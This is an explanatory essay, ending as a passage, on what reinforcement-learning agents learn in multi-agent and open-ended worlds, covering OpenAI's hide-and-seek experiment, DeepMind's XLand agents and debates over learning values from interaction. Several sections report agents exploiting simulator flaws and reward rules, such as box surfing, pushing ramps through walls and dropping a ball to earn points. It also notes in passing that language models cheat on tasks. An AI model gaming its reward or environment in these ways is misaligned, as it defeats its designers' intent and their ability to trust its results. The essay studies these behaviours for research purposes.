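# What reinforcement-learning agents acquire in open-ended and multi-agent worlds, and what this shows about learning values from interaction

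## What would count as learning values from the world?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In the 1990s this method produced a backgammon program that could compete with human experts, and later chess and Go programs stronger than any person. Researchers have since placed many agents together in simulated worlds, where they compete, cooperate and change one another's circumstances. What the agents learn there is relevant to the AI safety question of whether an AI could learn values from interacting with others, as people seem to, or would learn only what brings reward.

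### A game of sharing food

Vampire bats, for example, often give blood to unrelated roost-mates that have not fed. A bat can starve after two nights without blood, and it fails to find any on about 18% of nights. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) turns this into a two-player game. Each night, a randomly chosen player goes out to gather food and brings home one unit if healthy or nothing if exhausted. The gatherer then either splits the food evenly or, in one version of the game, keeps three quarters of it. A player that eats at least half a unit is healthy the next night; otherwise it is exhausted.

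What an agent perceives before it acts is its observation: here, whether it is gathering tonight and whether it is healthy. Its action is the split it chooses. Its reward is the food it eats that night, and neither player earns anything when the other eats. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, such as "when healthy and gathering, split evenly", and it is the part that training changes. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole game, with later rewards counting for less:

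return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read it as the chance that the game continues for another night, so γ = 0.9 means the game lasts ten nights on average.

Suppose the partner always splits evenly. A player that does the same eats half a unit every night, for a return of 0.5/(1 − γ). Keeping three quarters gives the player more that night but leaves the partner exhausted. If chance then picks the partner to gather, which happens half the time, the partner brings home nothing, both players go hungry, and neither recovers. The return from keeping, counted from a night on which the player gathers, is therefore 0.75/(1 − γ/2). The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, splitting is worth 5 units and keeping about 1.4, while at γ = 0.2, splitting is worth 0.63 and keeping 0.83. So even without a reward for generosity, a player does best by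 being generous if it expects to play for more than two nights. Mazzolini and Celani solved the game with equations and trained no agents, though they note that animals could find the same policy by trial and error.

### Worlds with other learners

That result depends on the partner being generous. Against a partner that always keeps three quarters, splitting evenly earns less than keeping three quarters at every discount factor. The best policy for one player depends on the policy the other has learned, so while both are learning, each player's problem keeps changing.

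The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, for any one agent, the others are part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they learn. Specialists call this non-stationarity. Because the change follows from the other agents' learning, an agent can't average it out like random noise. Standard single-agent methods assume fixed rules and may never settle when that assumption fails. According to *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to each other.

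The same instability can be useful. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, so it is rarely much too strong or too weak, and an agent that learns to exploit its own errors also learns to correct them.

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named the wider phenomenon an autocurriculum, a sequence of new problems that learning agents create for one another. They illustrate it with a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to enclose as much territory as possible. Once the player learns to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which has occupied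 people for millennia. An autocurriculum can also repeat itself. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so the learners may revisit the same few challenges for ever. For this reason, successful self-play systems usually train against many varied older policies as well as the latest one.

Open-ended training is meant to avoid such dead ends by changing the tasks so that there is always more to learn. Researchers have not agreed on a precise criterion for open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. Flicking through television channels does not qualify, because each channel may be new but the earlier ones do not help the observer predict the next. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead requires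 that an agent keep needing new and useful information about the environment to improve its performance further.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that training produces even though the reward function neither specifies nor directly rewards it. In the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the hiders gained 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. They received nothing for touching an object, yet they learned to move boxes. Sharing food in the bat game would also be emergent, because the reward counts only a player's own meals.

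### The claim

Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, describe a coming "era of experience" in which AI systems would learn from their own interactions and not only from human data. Sutton set out the idea in a lecture presented in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Some people also claim that an AI that learned by living in a world with others, as people do, would end up with values close to ours. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* compares giving AI our values to raising children, autonomous beings who come to share our values but can also reject them, and the forum post *Nature < Nurture for AIs* favours upbringing in its title. Others dispute the analogy. If Anyone Builds It's *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, for example, warns that an AI is very unlike a human infant.

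### Behaviour, capability, strategy and value

Testing the claim requires knowing what would count as a value. Suppose that an agent in a simulated world passes half its food to another. An observer can record this behaviour without knowing why it happened, and it may even be an accident. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reported that agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, but added that intention was hard to pinpoint because the behaviours often looked accidental, though they occurred consistently. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study artificial agents the way behavioural scientists study animals, by changing the conditions and watching what the agent does, because a score reveals little about the process behind it.

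A capability is something the agent can do, whether or not it usually does. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates capabilities that are latent in a language model, which suitable prompting or steering can bring out, from those that are absent and would need training. An agent that never shares may not know how, or it may know how and have no reason to. Rewarding it for sharing, or letting it use the same mechanism to feed itself, would show which explanation is right.

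Strategy and value are harder to separate, because both can produce the same choices for a long time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria by which someone consistently ranks options. By that definition, a player who always shares because sharing earns reward already has a value. The claim about human-like AI needs a narrower definition, in which a value is something an agent pursues for its own sake across situations, including those where doing so no longer earns reward.

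*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a single choice may not reveal whether a person wants something for itself or as a means to something else. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, and a helpful assistant should act differently in the two cases. The paper also proves that confusing means with ends can be disastrous. In its example, an agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a state where it loses 1 point per step, and after collecting the reward it waits a long time for another chance. A person who wants the reward will choose to enter that state. An AI may infer from such choices that the state is itself desirable, even slightly. If it does, and the reward is large and rare enough, its best policy by that mistaken measure is to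 stay there for good, which is the worst possible result by the person's own measure.

The simplest way to show that sharing in the bat game is a strategy is to remove its payoff. Mazzolini and Celani let chance alone decide each player's health, so that feeding a partner no longer made it a better gatherer. Keeping then became the best policy whatever the other settings. Changing the partner has a similar effect. If one player gathers on 90% of nights and the discount factor is between about 0.56 and 0.83, that player does best by keeping three quarters of its food, while its partner does best by splitting evenly. One looks selfish and the other kind, but both are maximising their own food.

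Changing the size of the harvest also helps test what an agent values. Giving away half stops benefiting the agent when the harvest falls below one unit, because half no longer keeps the partner healthy. It also stops benefiting the agent at two units, because the partner then needs only a quarter. The larger harvest is the weaker test, since an agent that valued its partner's health could keep the larger share and still leave the partner healthy. With the smaller harvest, only an agent that put some weight on the partner's meal itself would go on giving.

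Persistence does not prove a value either. Once training stops, the policy is fixed, and if nothing in the agent's observations shows that the payoff has gone, the agent will carry on as before. An experimenter can tell such a habit from a value by changing the means, for instance by putting the food behind a door that only the agent can open. A habit of passing food would be useless there, but an agent that valued the partner's meal and could work the door would open it. Even then, the agent might be pursuing some other goal that had merely coincided with the partner's welfare during training, an error called goal misgeneralisation.

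Tan and Hare (2013), in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, ran experiments of this kind on orphaned bonobos at a sanctuary in Kinshasa. When a bonobo with a pile of food could unlock a door and let in a companion, 12 of 14 did so at least once before the food was gone, and they tended to choose a stranger over a member of their own group. Opening the door also brought them company, so the experimenters removed that reward with a new apparatus. A bonobo could now pull a rope that let another reach food, but the two had no contact and the helper had no food within reach. Nine of ten helped at least once. They pulled for strangers in 40% of trials, compared with 12% when the stranger was in a different room and could not benefit. When the experimenters then moved the food to where the helper could eat it, none of the seven bonobos tested released the other, though all seven had shown beforehand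 that they could work the mechanism.

With so few animals the percentages are rough, but the pattern is informative. The bonobos gave up food in hand only when they got company in return. Without company, they were still willing to help when it took little from them. Human infants may go further. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020) reports that 19-month-olds repeatedly handed desirable food to a stranger.

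Closer testing has not always supported generous interpretations of animal behavior. Earlier work had found that a rat would free a trapped rat and so let it get at food, which looked like altruism. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) let rats choose repeatedly between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. They varied the number of pellets and the rats' access to food outside the sessions, and did not find altruistic sharing. In *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) reviewed tests in which an animal can reward a partner as well as itself, and found that many studies had never checked whether the animals understood the task. Such tests also need a comparison with no partner present and must rule out motives such as avoiding harassment.

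### Starting from nothing and starting from text

Unlike a bonobo, an artificial agent may have acquired its values from human writing rather than from interaction. DeepMind's agents learned from scratch, without any record of human interactions. If such an agent shares food, the explanation must lie in its reward, its world and its co-players, all of which the designers chose and can vary. A language model, however, has learned from an enormous body of human writing before it meets another agent. Heylighen argues that such models absorb human values along with knowledge, because both are in the statistical patterns of the text.

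Text can change how a language model behaves without any interaction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different mixtures of documents. Adding more text about AI systems that behave well cut the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and adding text about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A kind or deceitful act by a language-model agent may therefore come from its training text and not from its interactions with other agents.

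A dispute over invented conventions shows how hard it is to separate what models learn from interaction from what they learned from their training data. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues paired language models at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same symbol, and whole populations came to agree on one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating what the scientific literature says about such games. They showed the rules to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and named the best move after a success, and many also predicted that the population would eventually agree.

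A model's recognising a game does not prove that this knowledge produced the result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models they questioned believed they faced a single opponent. If each pair had kept the first symbol it matched on, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different symbols and the population would not have agreed on one. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established convention, which would not be expected if the models were following a memorised script. The reply makes a good case that interaction shaped which convention the group adopted, but it offers much less evidence about where an individual model's readiness to coordinate came from.

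The problem is worse for sharing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention that they informally asked models about their choices in this game, and most models' answers attributed the choices to existing literature. A fair split by such a model is weak evidence that it learned fairness from its partners. Barrie and Törnberg see strict control over the training text as the only general remedy. Tice and colleagues had that control, but their models were far smaller than those now in wide use.

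## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn?

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents from scratch, so the agents began by moving at random. Researchers still cite it because the agents found uses for tools that nobody had shown them and exploited flaws in the simulation that its designers had missed.

### The game

The game took place in a square arena in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid objects move and collide. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among boxes, ramps and fixed walls, and the layout changed from game to game. Some boxes were long panels that could serve as walls.

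At each step an agent could push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. No agent could move a locked object, and only the team that locked it could unlock it. Each agent received the positions and speeds of whatever was in front of it and in plain view, along with readings from distance sensors, but no images.

A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena, and neither team scored then. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Moving a box during those first 96 steps could therefore raise the hiders' score only later, by making them harder to see. An agent that strayed too far outside the arena lost 10 points.

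The agents trained through self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They ran copies of one neural network, though each acted on its own observations and memory. When agents had separate networks instead, they went through the same stages but needed more games.

Because one team's gain was the other's loss, both teams could improve greatly while the average score stayed the same. To measure progress, the researchers therefore also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

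### Six stages

At first the agents learned only to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them in place. Chasing was useless against a sealed shelter, which could keep the whole team out of sight for all 144 scored steps.

The shelters gave the seekers a reason to use the ramps. A seeker gained little by climbing one while the hiders were running about in the open, but once the hiders were behind locked boxes, a ramp was almost the only way in. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump inside.

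The hiders found a defence within about 10 million more games. They used the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, and sometimes they took a ramp into the shelter. They probably learned this quickly because they could already drag and lock boxes.

Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. No new stage appeared for roughly 270 million games. Then, after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers called this "box surfing". The hiders responded by learning to lock all the boxes before the seekers could move. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this sixth stage to 458 million games. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher,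 told Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the games took five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of why such training can take so long. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the first player earns a reward only by winning every round. If both play at random, the chance of this is 1/3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. If a learner always starts from the first round, the number of games it needs therefore grows exponentially with n. If it first masters the last round, then the last two, and so on, the number grows only in proportion to n. Surfing is a similar problem, because a seeker may earn nothing until it has brought a box to a ramp, climbed up, crossed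 onto the box and steered it to the shelter.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method that restarts games from positions the agents have already visited. It favours positions where the agents' estimates of future reward are uncertain or changing quickly. For example, when hiders are about to learn to build a shelter, many games start with a hider close to a box. In a simpler version of the arena with four stages, the method produced all four with half as much experience as ordinary self-play.

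### Why the agents could surf

An agent standing on a box could move the box by grabbing it and pushing itself forwards. This worked because grabbing an object attached the agent to it, and agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they were not on the ground. A real person standing on a crate cannot drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards.

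The designers understandably missed this. The rules for moving and grabbing are harmless as long as the agents stay on the floor, and the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp. The hiders had also locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, but an agent can still walk up a locked ramp. To predict surfing, the designers would have had to combine these rules with a situation that arose only because the hiders had learned to defend themselves against ramps. Baker told Benson that surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise.

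Baker and colleagues list surfing as the fifth stage of their agents' progress and also as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions are fair. Training strengthened surfing because, like climbing ramps, it helped seekers see the hiders more often. Nothing in the reward or the observations distinguished uses the designers intended from those they overlooked.

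### Other exploits

Packt Hub lists three more exploits that OpenAI reported in its video captions. In the first, hiders grabbed a box and ran away with it for ever. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about unexpected machine behaviour, that the first version of the playground had no boundary. The hiders had a head start, and they could run backwards indefinitely while holding up a barrier between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

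The other two exploits relied on errors in the simulated collisions. Hiders found that they could push a ramp through the wall at a corner of the arena if they got the angle right. This was a better defence than locking the ramp, because seekers could never reach it again. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Physics engines calculate collisions approximately, and an agent that plays hundreds of millions of games will come across rare cases in which the approximation fails. If one of those cases helps the agent win, training makes the behaviour that led to it more common.

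Dharna and colleagues separate cases in which an agent games a badly designed reward from cases in which it pursues the right objective by exploiting a weakness in the environment. They place hide-and-seek in the second group. A seeker that surfs to a shelter and finds the hiders is doing the intended task by unintended means. Hiders that run away forever are harder to classify, because they stay hidden but are no longer playing the game the researchers intended. Dharna and colleagues say this case could have gone in either group, because the researchers fixed the problem by changing both the arena and the reward.

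None of this shows that the agents were inclined to cheat, because they had no notion of fair play or of how a ramp or a wall ought to behave. Language models that cheat on tasks, by contrast, have read a great deal about what people count as cheating.

### Teamwork

The agents also learned to work as a team, with hiders dividing the work of preparing the arena. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These increases are meaningful even though they fall well short of double and triple, because the arena held a limited number of boxes and a team may not have needed to lock many more to be safe.

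The reward alone explains this cooperation. Every hider lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, so a hider that shut itself away and left a teammate outside would do as badly as the teammate. Locking a box on someone else's side of the shelter helped a hider as much as locking one on its own. The seekers were also rewarded as a team. In the food-sharing game, by contrast, an agent gained from being generous only if its partner's later behaviour made up for what it gave away. The hiders learned to coordinate, which is a real skill, but the designers had already given them identical interests.

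Running the same network probably also helped, since what one teammate learned was immediately available to the others. The agents with separate networks show that sharing a network was not essential.

### How much depended on the set-up

The six stages depended on the scale of training as well as on competition. The batch size is the amount of experience that training uses for each adjustment of the policy. With Baker and colleagues' standard batch size of 64,000, the agents took about 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, in which the hiders lock away the ramps. With a batch size of 32,000, they needed about as many games. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach that stage within the number of games allowed, possibly because a small batch contains too few examples of a rare but useful behaviour for training to tell it apart from luck.

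Simulating the game now takes less computing. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek world so that a single graphics processor could simulate more than 1.9 million steps per second. At that rate, 458 million games would take about 16 hours to simulate, not counting learning time.

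The second requirement was variety in the arena from game to game. When Baker and colleagues reduced it, fewer stages appeared. In some of these runs, the hiders never built shelters and instead learned to run away while holding boxes as shields. Training also needed far more experience if the arena was not guaranteed to contain enough long boxes, or if each agent had its own lock and could not undo a teammate's. A designer who wants shelters therefore has to supply suitable materials and rules, even if building is not directly rewarded.

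Hide-and-seek itself was less important. The researchers also tried variants that involved food or trapping, and these led to tool use as well.

### Competition and curiosity

Agents without opponents can also learn to handle objects if their designers reward them for exploring. Baker and colleagues compared their hide-and-seek agents with others that played no game. The training procedure counted how often these other agents had been in each state of the world and rewarded them more for reaching states they had rarely visited.

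The results depended on what counted as a state. In the simplest version, a state was only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so the curious agents could earn a reward only by moving boxes to new places, and they did. When a state included all the information the hide-and-seek agents received, the curious agents interacted with the boxes much less. At that level of detail almost every moment is new, so an agent can probably find novelty without touching a box. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in the video game *Pokémon Red*. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar screen images stayed in its starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the picture.

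Even when the curious agents moved boxes, they did so without apparent purpose, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. OpenAI concluded that, as simulated worlds grow larger, competition would be better than curiosity at producing skills relevant to people. The comparison does show that an opponent gives direction to an agent's activity. But people judged the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour more human-like largely by watching them, and building a barricade is bound to look purposeful to people who have played hide-and-seek. The comparison is evidence about how useful the agents' skills were, not about whether the agents cared about anything that people care about.

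### Did the skills carry over?

To better measure what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks, each with its own reward. They compared them with agents that had first trained on curiosity and agents that started from scratch.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear to the left or right and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
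| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked spot | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
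| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

The last result is the most surprising, because agents that had built shelters in many millions of games learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never built anything. OpenAI said the agents clearly could move objects precisely, but could not use that skill in another context with only a little further training.

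Baker and colleagues suggest that the parts of a skill had become entangled in the network. They propose that pretraining helped with three of the tasks because the agents could reuse their representations of objects and space, while the other two would have required them to reuse whole skills. A hider may have learned something like "block this doorway before the seekers start moving" without separating the doorway, the seekers and the timing. A person who learns to build a shelter usually learns something about building that is useful elsewhere, but this evidence suggests the agents did not. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed human-like but that it was unclear whether the knowledge behind it was organised in a human-like way.

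Other researchers questioned how much the experiment had added. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the company Nnaisense, told the magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it, after agents had already come up with new strategies in the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether the aim of such work is to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of people and other higher animals to solve new problems. The transfer tests suggest that these agents were fitted to a niche, since they adapted to new conditions mainly through more training, much as a species adapts over generations. DeepMind has since used a form of hide-and-seek to test agents that had never trained on it.

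The agents therefore learned a set of skills for winning one contest. The experiment gives no sign that they also acquired a preference that extended beyond it, such as wanting to stay hidden or to keep a teammate safe. Everything they learned to do with boxes and ramps, and for one another, improved their score. The five tasks could not have shown what the agents would pursue on their own, because each came with a new reward and new training and so tested only what they could learn to do. To look for a preference, an experimenter would have to stop training and put a hider where its usual habits would no longer hide it, such as an arena where a locked shelter would expose it and an open corner would conceal it. A hider that chose the corner would at least be pursuing concealment rather than just repeating the movements that used to bring reward.

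### The same game with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a model already trained on large amounts of human data. One hider prepared the arena, and then one seeker took its turn. The agents saw the world through generated images and acted by writing short computer programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote notes for the next round.

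The hiders were building shelters from panels by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth (at most 50 games). In 2019, the same behaviors took about 25 million and 100 million games to appear. One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The report's summary presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but its main text cautions that the numbers do not give a direct ratio. The 2019 agents had no prior knowledge and had to discover that objects can block a view and that a slope leads upwards. The newer agents already knew such things and had to learn to apply them in a particular world through a camera and a set of commands. They may also have known about the original experiment, since OpenAI's account of the shelters and ramps had been public for seven years. *AgentGarten*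 is good evidence that a model can apply general knowledge after a little practice, but it is much weaker evidence than the 2019 experiment about what competition can teach an agent that has no prior knowledge.

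## What does training on millions of different tasks add?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents became very good at one game, but little of what they had learned helped them with other tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, July 2021) describes how DeepMind researchers trained agents on millions of tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world they built for the experiment, and then tested them on games the agents had never played.

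### Worlds, goals and co-players

A task in XLand consists of a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. The world is a layout of floors and ramps at different heights, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Even a nine-by-nine-tile world has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other makes an object or a player vanish for three seconds and then return to its starting point.

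A game has up to three players and lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The agent sees the world from its own position, senses whether it is holding something, and receives its own goal but not those of its co-players. The co-players may do anything from standing still to playing as well as the best earlier agent.

Software builds the goals from simple conditions that are either true or false at any given moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal is a list of alternatives, and each alternative is a list of conditions that must all be true at once. The player earns 1 point for each step when at least one alternative is satisfied, and nothing otherwise.

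In one example from Stooke and colleagues, a player has two ways to earn. It can hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or it can be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Suppose the player is standing next to the yellow sphere with empty hands, and an empty-handed opponent is in view. To find the reward, write 1 for each true condition and 0 for each false one, multiply the conditions within each alternative, add the results and cap the sum at 1:

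reward = min(0 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 1, 1) = 1

If the opponent now picks up the yellow sphere, the last condition becomes false, the sum falls to 0 and the player stops earning reward. The player could earn reward again by picking up a purple sphere and staying close to the yellow one.

Combining players' goals produces games that range from pure competition to pure cooperation. Suppose one player must hold a yellow sphere and the other must be near a yellow pyramid. Each goal is either met or not, which gives four possible outcomes. Three reward at least one player and one rewards both, so Stooke and colleagues give this game a cooperativeness of one third. Hide-and-seek scores 0, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 1. A goal can depend on where a co-player is or what it is holding, but not on whether the co-player is receiving reward, so no player in XLand has a social preference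 built into its reward.

DeepMind's summary describes the goals as text. A commenter on the forum post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* objects that it makes little sense to think of the agent as receiving goals in language. The agent receives each goal as a coded formula with a few fixed kinds of parts, and it has learned nothing from human writing.

### Three nested loops

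Most tasks in so large a collection are too hard or too easy for a given agent to learn from. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by putting reinforcement learning inside two slower processes. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's network every few seconds, using the tasks the agent is currently playing.

Over hours, a task generator changes those tasks. It has the agent and a policy that acts at random each play a new task ten times. It accepts the task if the random policy does badly and the agent reliably beats it but rarely scores very high. The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so the researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and compared them at intervals on a separate set of tasks. When one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and better on one, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly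 altered the copy's thresholds.

Generations of agents succeed one another over days. Each new generation begins by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joins the pool of co-players. To encourage exploration, the first two generations were rewarded for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that is already getting reward risks losing it by disturbing the world, which may discourage the agent from touching anything.

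Task selection mattered more than any other part of the method the researchers tested. Without it, agents in the later stage of training scored about 65% lower at the 10th percentile, which measures performance on the games they found hardest. Agents that started from scratch with neither task selection nor the exploration reward learned nothing useful.

### Games the agents had never played

Training ran for five generations. According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At normal speed, that would be roughly 850 years of play.

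Stooke and colleagues then tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks without further training. It earned some reward in 95% of them. Nearly all the rest were impossible even for a person, since they required the player to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. To compare games whose possible scores differed widely, they divided the agent's score in each game by an estimate of what the best mixture of their existing agents could achieve. The final agent's median was 112%, and it reached at least 82% in nine tenths of the games. These scores are relative to other agents, not to people or perfect play.

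It also scored an average of 585 points out of 900 on 42 hand-designed tasks, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek. As a hider, it moved away from the seeker and often climbed a ramp to the far side of a platform. Hide-and-seek was new to the agent, but its parts were familiar because other training games had rewarded the agent for seeing another player. The test shows that the agent could combine familiar conditions in new ways, which the OpenAI agents never had to do.

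Further training also worked much better than it had for the hide-and-seek agents. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, 30 minutes of practice per task raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. Training on many tasks seems to have given the agent skills it could reuse, whereas the hide-and-seek agents' skills were tied to their one game.

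### When the agent did not know what to do

Some of these skills were general habits for dealing with unfamiliar situations. In one test, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both the yellow and the black, but the yellow and the black were not near each other. The answer is a line with purple in the middle. For most of a minute, the agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and moved them again, and it stopped when it happened on the right arrangement.

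The agent did this without observing its reward, so it had to recognise from the image that its goal was satisfied. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the activity in its network, with at least 80% accuracy, whether it was in a rewarding state.

In another test, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in the training worlds. It began throwing objects around. By luck, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, and the agent immediately froze it there and walked up. The researchers suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects because it was looking for a ramp hidden under them, or because it had just learned to move things around when it was making no progress. It failed when a task needed several such ramps.

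The agent also switched between the alternatives in its goal. It was about to take a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere, and it put the pyramid next to the sphere instead, which satisfied another alternative. This is less surprising than the ramp, because the researchers designed the network to estimate the value of each alternative separately and pursue the most promising one.

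More training sometimes replaced an exploit with the behaviour the designers intended. One task rewarded the agent whenever a ball was neither touching the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's grip. A fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the ball and dropped it, earning points while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and pinned it against a wall with its body, which often earned points for the rest of the game. This method earned more reward than the exploit, although the reward rule still did not distinguish between them.

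Other failures show what the agent had learned from its training worlds. None of those worlds contained an inescapable pit, and when the agent faced a chasm in a test, it fell in and stayed there.

### Cooperation and conflict

To study how the agents treated one another, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final agent during its training and had every version play every other, and itself, in 1,000 worlds. In one game, the agent could earn its reward with either of two spheres, which were equally far from where it had to take them. The other player's goal was to have one of those spheres. Later versions of the agent increasingly left that sphere alone, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward on average.

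The agent also played a version of chicken, a game in which each player gains most by pressing ahead while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither yields. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with a copy of itself and became more domineering against versions of itself from very early in training.

An agent that shares with strong opponents and dominates weak ones may only be doing what earns the most reward, so the games between copies are weak evidence of growing goodwill. Stooke and colleagues suggest more simply that cooperation takes two capable players and an early version may be too clumsy for it. Training had also set the agents against stronger and stronger opponents, against whom a clash is more likely to go badly. The versions never trained against each other, so whatever they did in chicken came from habits they had formed in other games. DeepMind's warning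 that such behaviour often looked accidental applies here too. The researchers recorded what the agents chose but did not vary the payoffs to find out why.

### Learning a new task within minutes

The XLand agent could experiment within a game, but its designers had not trained it to improve from one attempt to the next. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team addressed this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, played in a new version of XLand where objects could combine. When a yellow sphere touched a black cube, for instance, both might disappear and be replaced by a purple cube. Some of these rules were hidden, so a player had to discover them by experimenting.

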